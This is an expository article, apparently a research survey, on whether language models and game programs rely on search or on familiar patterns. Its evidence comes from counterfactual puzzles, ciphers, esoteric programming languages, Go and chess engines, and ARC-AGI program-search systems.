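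On the simplest puzzles, people were right 75% of the time across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3 and 45% for GPT-4. People's accuracy hardly changed from one alphabet to another, but the models' accuracy fell when letters moved, and fell most with symbols. Yet on the check questions, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, and the previous letter 97% of the time even when letters had moved.

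Only some changes had this effect. In a second task, models had to fill the blank in a three-by-three grid of digits. Moving the blank from its usual bottom right corner lowered GPT-4's score from 81% to 48%, while people did slightly better. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to either score. So one unfamiliar feature of a task can greatly lower a model's score while another barely affects it, and it is hard to guess in advance which will matter.

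The Los Angeles researchers Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied to an earlier version of this criticism in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They argued that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which language models were known to do badly. They let GPT-4 write and run short programs. Without being prompted to, it used them to convert each letter to its position in the alphabet, then worked out the rule from those numbers. Its accuracy rose to about the human level. It did equally well with a second alphabet they had made up for the purpose, which rules out memorisation of the published puzzles.

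According to the reported error counts, this version of GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 puzzles in which letters moved one step and 30 of 60 in which they moved two. Nearly half of its errors followed a valid alternative rule, and people made such errors at a similar rate. For example, in an alphabet that begins *x y l k w*, a puzzle might change *x k l y w* to *x y l k w*. The intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters also fits.

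The reply shows that GPT-4 could find and state the right relation in an alphabet it had never seen. It is less convincing about counting, because the version without code was told to give only the answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning. The improvement could have come from the writing. Lewis and Mitchell also object that one can see which letter follows *b* without knowing that *b* is the sixth letter. GPT-4's success on the check questions supports this objection for puzzles with a step of one, but not for puzzles with a step of two. On one type of these, GPT-4 got nine out of ten wrong because it assumed the gap was one instead of using code to measure it.

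Even if the model succeeded only because it could run code, that wouldn't be evidence for search, because the programs only looked up the letters' positions. Replacing the letters with numbers turned the puzzle into a kind of number sequence common in school textbooks, so the model had translated an unfamiliar problem into one it could already solve.

Long, Xu and Parhi gave the scrambled-alphabet puzzles to five newer models in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026).

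| Model | Step of one | Step of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In the earlier research, people scored 51.5% on the puzzles with a step of two. Four of the five models beat the human average on the harder set, and the best model's score leaves little room for a gap. Long and colleagues did not test the ordinary alphabet, so it is unclear how much of the weaker models' trouble came from the scrambling. They also don't say whether the models could run code. The puzzles had been public for well over a year.

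The weaker models did worst at repairing a sequence with one wrong letter. On those puzzles with a step of two, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% and GLM-5.3 scored 7%. The scores may be low partly because the marking accepted only the intended answer. GPT-4 with code had failed all twenty of its repair puzzles, but sixteen of its answers followed a valid alternative rule.

### Ciphers before and after reasoning training

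In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, *cat* becomes *png*, and with a shift of 12 it becomes *omf*. You decode a message by counting back the same number of places. The two shifts are equally easy for anyone who can count, but people on the internet have long used a shift of 13 to hide jokes and plot endings, while hardly anyone uses 12.

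According to *Strategy-Induct* (2026), earlier research had found that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B decoded shift ciphers well at shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and less well at rarer ones. The paper also tested having models derive written instructions for a task, which helped most at the rare shifts. The instructions may have helped by including the step of continuing from the other end of the alphabet when the letters run out.

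*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) had predicted this sort of result from the way models learn. A system trained to predict text should be sensitive to how probable an answer is, even when the task has only one right answer and probability is irrelevant. A model should therefore decode a message more accurately if the hidden sentence is one people would plausibly write.

After OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024, the same research group tested whether the new kind of training had removed the effect. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) compared o1-preview with five earlier models on common and rare versions of five tasks. The earlier models did much better on the common version of at least some tasks, while o1-preview scored about the same on both versions. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from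 the first letters of words 100% of the time, and from the second letters 99.9%.

But when McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, part of the gap came back. When o1-preview had to sort words that all began with *i*, it did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the encoded sentence was likely, but it was better at 13 when the sentence was less likely. Across the ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote more hidden reasoning for the rarer shift, 12, even where its accuracy was the same.

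This is cleaner evidence than the sums in base 9, because decoding a strange sentence takes the same steps as decoding an ordinary one, and only the familiarity of the answer differs. Reasoning training had narrowed the gap in accuracy, and some of the remaining difference appeared as extra work on the strange sentences.

### Renamed plans and altered mathematics

PlanBench, a collection of planning problems, includes Blocksworld puzzles, in which the solver has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Another version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps all the rules but gives the actions misleading names, so that "pick up" becomes "attack". Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which created PlanBench, reported in 2024 that o1-preview solved about 98% of the ordinary puzzles and 53% of the renamed ones. Every standard language model the group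 tested solved less than 5% of the renamed puzzles. A conventional planning program solves all the puzzles in both sets, because it searches through the possible moves and doesn't use the meanings of their names.

That is an advantage of search, in this case outcome search. But it doesn't show that o1-preview failed for lack of search, because the same model, with whatever ability it had to search, solved nearly all the puzzles under their usual names.

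Several collections make similar changes to mathematics problems. GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple published in 2024, rewrites school word problems with new names and numbers. One version also adds an irrelevant remark. For example, a problem about counting the kiwis somebody picked mentions that five were smaller than average, and some models subtract the five. These remarks cut some models' scores by more than half. MATH-Perturb, from 2025, alters competition problems so that the original method no longer works, which lowered OpenAI's o1-mini's score by about 16 percentage points. RoR-Bench, also from 2025, changes a phrase in elementary problems, and leading reasoning models of the time lost more than half of their accuracy on some of these problems.

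In these problems, nobody tells the model that a rule has changed, so it first has to notice that the familiar method doesn't apply. Reasoning training may not help it notice this much if the training mostly rewards applying a known method correctly.

### Programming in obscure languages

Tests from 2026 change much more than one rule. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 short programming problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes, in languages that hobbyists invented to be awkward. Brainfuck has eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any effect. A program in Shakespeare reads like the script of a play. GitHub, the main public store of code, lists about 685,000 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare.

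The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. No model scored above 11.2% in any of the obscure languages, although the prompt included the language's documentation. In Whitespace, no model solved any problems.

Modest amounts of search barely helped. GPT-5.4 solved 2.5% of the Brainfuck problems at the first attempt and 6.2% when it could run its program, see the results and revise it up to five times. Sharma and Chopra also drew eight programs for each problem and counted it as solved if any of them worked, which gives the score a perfect judge would get by choosing among the eight. In Befunge-98, whose programs run in several directions across a grid, allowing eight attempts raised GPT-5.4's score from 5.0% to 8.8%.

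Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) used the same problems in four of the five languages, but with a different *harness*, the software that controls a model's input, its memory and what it can run. Each model could now keep files between problems and run its programs any number of times. It could submit up to three answers per problem for hidden tests. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, including every one in Whitespace.

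Among the other models, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. On a standard test of repairing Python software, GPT-5.4 scored 78.2% and Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8%. Someone who looked only at this familiar test would have thought GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 were about equally good programmers.

The best models usually wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it directly, a method Sharma and colleagues call *metaprogramming*. On one early problem, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, and that version passed. In Python, the model could name each memory cell and reuse the same code for every comparison or carry, instead of keeping track of them symbol by symbol.

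When Sharma and colleagues banned this method but still allowed unlimited test runs, GPT-5.4's score in Brainfuck fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. Without a way to turn the problems into familiar code, testing was not enough to solve most of them. The better harness, with its unlimited testing, probably still helped a good deal, because GPT-5.4 had solved only about five problems with five rounds of revision. The two setups differ in other ways too, so it is hard to say how much each part contributed.

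In another experiment, weaker models got help with Brainfuck. Some got written advice to use a generator, build reusable parts and test them. Others got the same advice and a small library of working Python code for building generators, which contained no solutions to the problems.

| Model | No help | Written advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 of 80 | 12 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
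| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 of 80 | 8 of 80 | 53 of 80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 of 80 | 3 of 80 | 7 of 80 |

All three models could already run and revise programs without limit, but Sonnet 4.6 did as well as Opus 4.6 only after it could reuse tools that a stronger model had built. In another comparison, Sharma and colleagues varied the number of test runs. More runs helped Opus 4.6 in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98 but helped Sonnet 4.6 only in Befunge-98. Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom however many runs it had.

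These results support a combination of search and reuse. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 searched by testing and revising their programs, but most of the code they tested was of a familiar kind. For the strongest model, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar languages is nearly total when it has to write the program with little or no feedback, but almost disappears when it can build tools and test them. For Kimi K2.5, the gap is large in both settings. Sharma and colleagues can't rule out that the models saw some code in these languages during training, because outsiders studying closed models can establish only that the languages are rare in public code.

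### What a gap can establish

A lower score on a fair variant of a familiar task shows that the model depended on the familiar form, but it doesn't show that search would have prevented the drop. Models did better at base-9 addition and rare cipher shifts when they had a better description or demonstration of the procedure.

Search may still help with such tasks. A model that applies a procedure unreliably could try several answers and check each by working backwards to catch mistakes.

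People depend on familiar forms too. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse on their variants when short of time, but suppose that they would recover with enough time to think and revise. They did not test this. Lewis and Mitchell did test people, and found that scrambling the alphabet hardly affected their performance on the simplest letter puzzles. With one added complication, such as a longer string or a reversed order, people's average accuracy fell to 36%, close to GPT-3's 33%. Replacing the letters with symbols in these harder puzzles also lowered people's accuracy substantially.

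## Board games played with and without search

In the tests with obscure programming languages, the better harness helped in several ways at once. Board games allow a cleaner comparison because a modern Go or chess program has a trained network and a separate search procedure, so researchers can switch off the search without changing the network.

### How the network and the search work together

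AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned Go by playing against itself, without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its network, which has two outputs. The *policy* gives each legal move a probability, which serves as an initial estimate of how good the move is. The *value* estimates the current player's chance of winning. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used a separate network for each.

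The program combines the two in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats these steps:

1. From the current position, pick the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average of the values found so far beyond that move. U is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy's probability for the move and N is how often the search has already tried it.
2. Keep picking moves this way, for both players, until you reach a position the search has not examined.
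3. Run the network on that position to get its value and a policy for the moves that follow.
4. Add the value to the averages of all the moves that led there.

Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.4, the bonus is exactly P / (1 + N), and an untried move has an average of zero. The search tries A first, and the resulting position has a value of 0.4. The next two rounds also try A, but find a strong reply by the opponent and return 0.1 each. A's average is now 0.2 and its bonus is 0.6 / 4 = 0.15, for a total of 0.35. B's total is still 0.4, so the search tries B. If the value there is 0.7, B's total rises to 0.7 + 0.4 / 2 = 0.9, and the search continues with B.

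After many rounds, the program favours the move it has tried most often. Training then adjusts the policy towards each move's share of the tries, and the value towards the actual winner of the game, so the next search starts from better estimates. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) adds that the network learns little from a search that mostly repeats the network's initial choice of move.

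Silver and colleagues measured playing strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 when it had five seconds to search before each move. Its network alone, playing the move it rated most probable without any search, reached 3,055. That is close to the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 (3,144), but well below the version that beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016 (3,739).

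This comparison uses the same network with and without search, but search takes more computation because each round runs the network again. Running the network a thousand times on one position would mostly return the same answer. The extra computation helps because search runs the network on different positions.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Through search during training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known.

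### Chess with the search done beforehand

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of a chess engine's skill a network can learn. They took ten million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, to score each legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict these 15 billion scores. During play, the network scores every legal move, and the software plays the one with the highest score.

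The largest network was rated 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that people often resign in lost positions where programs play on. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data.

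The table compares it with AlphaZero, which extends AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, and with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same kind.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 rounds of search | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
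| Leela, 400 rounds of search | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

A player that uses only the value tries each legal move and compares the values of the resulting positions. Strictly, this is outcome search one move deep. The method of Ruoss and colleagues is too, because their software scores every candidate move by its expected result. They call it searchless because it never explicitly examines the opponent's replies.

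The network's skill is amortised search, because it comes from searches Stockfish had already run. Scoring all the moves one after another would have taken Stockfish 8,864 days. Ruoss and colleagues think a network trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the engine that labelled its data, and theirs finished 412 points below it. The network also needed Stockfish's help to finish some games. When many moves looked almost certain to win, it could switch from one winning plan to another, so the software let Stockfish choose the move.

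A network can also become strong without learning from tree search. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play five board games, including small versions of Go and chess. Each network predicts the result of each move. Training gradually makes moves with better predicted results more likely, and uses the games that follow to correct the predictions. The method learned up to four times as efficiently as existing methods. The networks still store the results of trial and error, but the trials are moves in actual games rather than positions in a search tree.

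### Looking ahead inside the network

Even with the search procedure off, a network may do some search internally by looking ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that Leela's policy network represents later moves of the correct line in some positions, and that these representations affect which move it plays. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line.

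The result of this look-ahead does not always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela's network would choose at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output was a different one. Most of these solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually replaced them with a quieter move. When the researchers adjusted the network to counteract its preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

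Safe play is usually sensible, so the network seems to have reused a habit in positions where it fails. A very small search would have prevented most of the errors, because in 97% of the puzzles the network's own value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose.

### Trading training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far extra training can replace search during play. He used Hex, in which two players place pieces on a board of hexagons and each tries to connect two opposite sides. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move.

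On a 9 × 9 board, a network trained with ten times as much computation needed about one-fifteenth as much search computation to play at the same level. If a network had to search 225 positions per move to reach some level, one with ten times the training would need to search about 15, and one with a hundred times the training would need to search 1.

Jones's explanation, which resembles the reasoning behind Hubinger and colleagues' formula, is that search during play has to improve only one choice, while training is spread over every position that might come up. But search has to be repeated at every move, whereas training is done once. Jones's networks played the same game on the same size of board as in training, so his exchange rate doesn't show how much search extra training would replace on an unfamiliar problem.

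*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of adding search to a transformer trained on text records of games. In external search, a separate program builds the tree and calls the model to evaluate positions. In most of the games, the model also works out which moves are legal and what the board looks like after each one. The ratings in the table are comparable only within a row, and zero is the rating of a basic tree search with no learned knowledge.

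| Game | Model without search | 100 rounds | Most search tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1,367 | 1,435 | 1,707 (2,000 rounds) |
| Fischer random chess | 1,278 | 1,377 | 1,602 (2,000 rounds) |
| Connect Four | 98 | 342 | 499 (1,000 rounds) |
| Hex | 713 | 884 | 1,048 (500 rounds) |

The model without search was only slightly better than the basic search in Connect Four but far better in chess. The table somewhat overstates the gain from search in Connect Four and Hex, because the model without search used a weaker method of reading its scores in those two games.

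In internal search, the model trains on written examples of search trees, then writes out its own tree as part of its answer. It played better when it wrote larger trees. In one position, its first choice was wrong, but it found the only winning move after examining the main candidates one step further. As with the blicket detector, a model that has learned to search still has to run a new search on each problem.

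### Unfamiliar boards

Fischer random chess, also called Chess960, shuffles the pieces on the back row so that memorised openings are of little use. Schultz and colleagues had included it in their model's training. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network to copy Stockfish's best moves in ordinary chess, without any Chess960 games, and then entered it in tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish.

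The network finished 115 points above Stockfish's level 2 in ordinary chess, but 124 points below it in Fischer random chess. It still made legal moves more than 99% of the time, so it carried over the rules much better than its judgement of which moves were good. Against opponents on Lichess, many of them human, its ratings in the two games were almost the same. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also lose the benefit of memorised openings in Fischer random chess, while Stockfish searches in the same way whatever the starting position.

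They also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. The network finished last, but this result is weaker evidence about search because its opponent had the rules of Horde built in, while nothing in the network's input indicated that the goal had changed.

General-purpose language models play worse in unfamiliar chess positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested models on common opening positions, positions reached by random moves, and boards with randomly placed pieces. With little or no reasoning, the models played at the level of random moves when the pieces were randomly placed, and they made illegal moves much more often. Reasoning helped, but its relative benefit per token was smaller in unfamiliar positions.

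Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their most robust evidence of a failure to generalise. But whether a move is legal depends on fixed rules, and checking it doesn't require comparing possible futures. Schultz and colleagues' model made legal moves on 99.6% of randomly generated boards without search. The illegal moves therefore suggest that the general models had not learned the rules reliably enough, a problem that more training on chess could fix.

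### Beating KataGo with circular groups

Search can also fail in unfamiliar positions. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is superhuman with as few as 64 rounds of search per move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker specifically to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

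The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. The attacker isn't good at Go in general, since human amateurs can beat it. A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time.

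With no search, KataGo lost all 1,000 of its test games. With 4,096 rounds of search per move, it lost 97.3%. It lost 82% of 50 games with a million rounds per move and 72% of 50 games with ten million. Searching ten million rounds takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

The way tree search works may explain why large amounts of it helped so little. The search averages the network's values for the positions it reaches. If the network wrongly rates the ring as safe in nearly all of them, averaging more values gives the same wrong answer. The policy can also steer the search away from the moves that would reveal the danger. The search corrects the mistake only when it goes deep enough to reach positions where the ring has been captured.

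KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training games, and the resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against this defence and two others: nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender, and a new Go program that used a transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of network.

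| Defence | Search rounds per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because each faced a different attacker, though all three attackers used some version of the ring. In some cases, more search largely solved the problem. Another attacker beat the defender from the nine rounds in 81% of games when the defender had 512 rounds of search per move, but in only 4% when the defender had 4,096.

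Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because playing only copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore such positions. Amateurs easily learn to handle them. These results cover KataGo's networks up to May 2024, and later networks may be harder to beat.

### From closed games to open problems

In board games, unlike most problems, the rules determine exactly what follows from each move and who has won at the end. A program can therefore search millions of possible sequences of moves without mispredicting their results. Schultz and colleagues showed that a model can learn to predict the next position, but they trained it on large collections of games that existing engines had scored. They leave open how to design a value estimate for general conversation.

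A mathematical proof or a computer program can be closer to a game, because a proof checker or a set of tests can reject a bad candidate however highly the network rates it. For a business plan, a system may have only its own estimate of success to guide its search. KataGo's losses show that search can fail badly when the estimate is mistaken, even with exact rules. In some problems the rules are also unknown, so a system has to discover them before it can plan.

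Amortised search depends on repetition. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games during its longest training run, and Ruoss and colleagues had an engine that could score billions of moves. Nobody can train a system this way for a single problem whose solution is unknown, but practice on related problems may help.

The chess results also weaken the hope that an AI that doesn't plan will have no goals. Ruoss and colleagues' network doesn't explicitly plan beyond its next move, yet it wins from a wide range of positions against opponents who try to stop it. Nate Soares used "wants" for this pattern of behaviour, which a network can learn from a planner's decisions without running the planner's search.

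## Grid puzzles solved by writing and testing programs

In Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, unlike in Go or chess, the solver has to work out the rule from a few examples. Many systems do this by writing short programs and running them on the examples.

### The puzzles and how people do on them

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair. The solver then gets a new input grid and has at most two attempts to produce the matching output with every cell correct. Grids can have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colours. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that every puzzle has a different rule, and that the rules assume only basic knowledge, such as counting, that children have by about age four.

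This made-up puzzle is easier than the real ones. In the first example, the input is a black three-by-three grid with one blue cell at the left end of the top row, and in the output the whole top row is blue. In the second, the input has one red cell in the middle of the bottom row, and in the output the whole bottom row is red. The new input has a green cell in the top row and a yellow cell in the bottom row, so the natural answer is a green top row and a yellow bottom row.

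*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 in which each grid contains a framed pattern with a few coloured cells scattered around it. The solver has to rotate or flip the pattern in whichever of eight ways matches the scattered cells, and output only the contents of the frame. The paper also analysed people's wrong answers and found that people often seem to have settled on a simpler rule than the intended one.

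The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests and a yearly competition, keeps some puzzles secret so that nobody can train on the answers. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), the foundation divided the secret ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2024 into 100 *semi-private* ones, for models that need an internet connection, and 100 *private* ones, for programs that run offline. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025, with 120 puzzles of each kind and harder rules. Its rules may have several interacting parts, steps that each depend on the one before, or symbols whose meaning the puzzle defines.

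Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every one. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues had two to ten members of the public try each puzzle, and kept only the puzzles that at least two of them solved. So people can solve all of these puzzles, but according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025), the average person scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 3% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

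### Why models scored near zero

Language models, including some recent ones, do very badly on ARC-AGI-2 when they have to answer without writing out any reasoning. Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026, scores 1.5% on the semi-private puzzles this way. Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, trained it on 37,201 examples of giving the answer grid immediately, and it still scored only 2.08%.

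Such scores may partly reflect difficulty reading grids as text rather than a failure of reasoning. When Nguyen and Trinh changed the prompt to state each grid's size and put each row on its own line, the score of a related model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, rose by about five percentage points.

Some answers failed because of a fault unrelated to the puzzles. Qwen3.8-27B sometimes produced its end-of-turn marker while it was still listing the rows of a grid, and the software then returned an empty answer. This happened in 11 of 26 requests on ten puzzles that the model was known to be able to solve. Blocking the marker and allowing only valid grids as answers raised the score on these puzzles from 36.7% to 66.7%.

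In one test, Nguyen and Trinh stopped the model's reasoning if it reached 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and made it answer. Only 8% of these forced answers were right, compared with 62% when the model finished by itself. The puzzles that take longest are probably also the hardest, so a higher limit would not have produced right answers to all of them.

These problems lowered scores, but they can't explain a score of 1.5%, because the same model scored 42.4% on the same puzzles, also presented as text, when it could reason at length before answering. The higher score doesn't show that the model needed search, since longer reasoning also adds computation.

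### How program search works

On a grid puzzle, *program search* usually goes like this:

1. Write several programs that each turn an input grid into an output grid.
2. Run each program on the example inputs and compare the results with the example outputs.
3. Discard the programs that fail, or revise them in light of their errors and test them again.
4. Run the surviving programs on the new input, and submit the two outputs that most of them agree on.

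In the made-up puzzle, a program that fills the top row with the colour of the coloured cell passes the first example but fails the second. A program that extends the coloured cell to the right also fails the second example, because it leaves the bottom left cell black. A revised version that extends the cell in both directions passes both examples.

A program can pass every example and still give the wrong answer on the new input. One program might fill the row of every coloured cell, while another finds the first coloured cell and fills only that row. Both pass, since neither example has more than one coloured cell, but they give different answers on the new input, which has coloured cells in two rows. The vote helps choose between them. If seven of ten surviving programs fill both rows, that answer is submitted first.

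Nguyen and Trinh measured how often this problem comes up. Of 344 programs that Qwen3.8-27B wrote for the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, 98 reproduced all the examples, and 76 of those 98 gave the right answer on the new input.

This is a search over hypotheses, so success on ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 is no evidence of outcome search.

### From brute force to learned proposals

The first large public competition on these puzzles took place in 2020. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) notes that the best entries mostly searched through programs in special-purpose languages. Such a language might have commands for rotating a grid, picking out the largest object or changing a colour, and the software tries combinations of them. The paper also notes that scores improved only slowly for several years after the competition.

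The number of possible programs grows quickly with each added step. Nguyen and Trinh built a language of this kind to generate practice puzzles. In their language, 129,600 different programs pick an object, transform its shape and draw the result. Allowing one or two extra steps after the transformation raises the number to 88.4 million. A solver that tries them all spends nearly all its time on programs that no person would consider.

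In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt instead used a language model, GPT-4o, to write the candidate programs. His system sampled many Python programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. He reported the result in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. The model had learned from human code which operations people tend to combine, so the system tested far fewer pointless programs than brute force would. People in Yaman and colleagues' experiment who could see what the items were had a similar advantage.

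That year, the competition record on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%. Scores rose at about the same pace on a separate leaderboard that allowed large commercial models and a thousand times as much computing, which surprised ARC Prize (2024). The best competition systems updated a model's weights on each test puzzle instead of writing programs.

In 2024, Li and colleagues had a language model write new puzzle generators, then used the resulting puzzles to train one model to write programs and another to output the answer grid directly. Each approach can avoid errors that the other makes. For instance, a program doesn't miscopy a cell in a large grid, and a model that answers directly doesn't have to state the rule as code. Nguyen and Trinh had Qwen3.8-27B use both approaches, and gave priority to the output of any program that reproduced all the examples. The model solved 50 of 172 test grids,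 including all 41 that it had solved with direct answers alone.

In 2025, the most successful program searches were *refinement loops*, which repeatedly propose, check and revise an answer to one puzzle. Jeremy Berman's system evolved instructions in plain English. Eric Pang's system evolved Python programs and built up a library of useful code as it went. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) reports that Berman's system scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, while Pang's scored 77.1% and 26.0%.

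The company Poetiq built a loop around commercial models. The Decoder's *the arc benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless ai optimization* describes how the loop has a model write code for the puzzle, runs and checks the code, fixes errors, and combines several independent runs. With Gemini 3 Pro, the loop raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%.

Another system from 2025, SOAR, trained a language model on the records of its own program searches, so that later searches started from better proposals. This is a form of amortised search and resembles the way AlphaGo Zero used its search to train its network. ARC Prize (2025) reports that SOAR reached 52% on ARC-AGI-1.

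### Search without a neural network

AlexNot, a program from 2026, searches for solutions without a language model. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* as an evolutionary search for the program that best compresses the examples. A short program that reproduces a grid is more compact than a list of all the cells, so the search favours programs that are short and accurate. It uses hand-written pattern-matchers to help choose which programs to try.

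AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger put this score on a par with the top three entries in the 2025 competition, which scored between 12.64% and 24.03%, but those entries were tested on private puzzles, and a program's developers can study the public ones. Still, AlexNot's score is well above Qwen3.8-27B's score without reasoning, and the ARC Prize Foundation had removed from ARC-AGI-2 the puzzles that brute force could solve.

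AlexNot's programmers built in the kinds of pattern that people notice. They chose each pattern-matcher with these puzzles in mind, so Chollet's warning that programmers may do part of the solving applies more to AlexNot than to a language model.

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the winner of the 2025 competition, and scored 31.53% on the competition's public leaderboard. In Nguyen and Trinh's tests, the later released version of NVARC averaged about 29% by itself on the semi-private puzzles, and repeated runs of the same system typically differed by about two points. The combination may therefore have helped only slightly.

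### From 24% to 91% in a year

Systems in the competition have to run without internet access, so they can't use commercial models such as ChatGPT or Claude. Each system has twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 chips for 240 hidden puzzles. NVARC won in 2025 with a score of 24.03% on the private puzzles.

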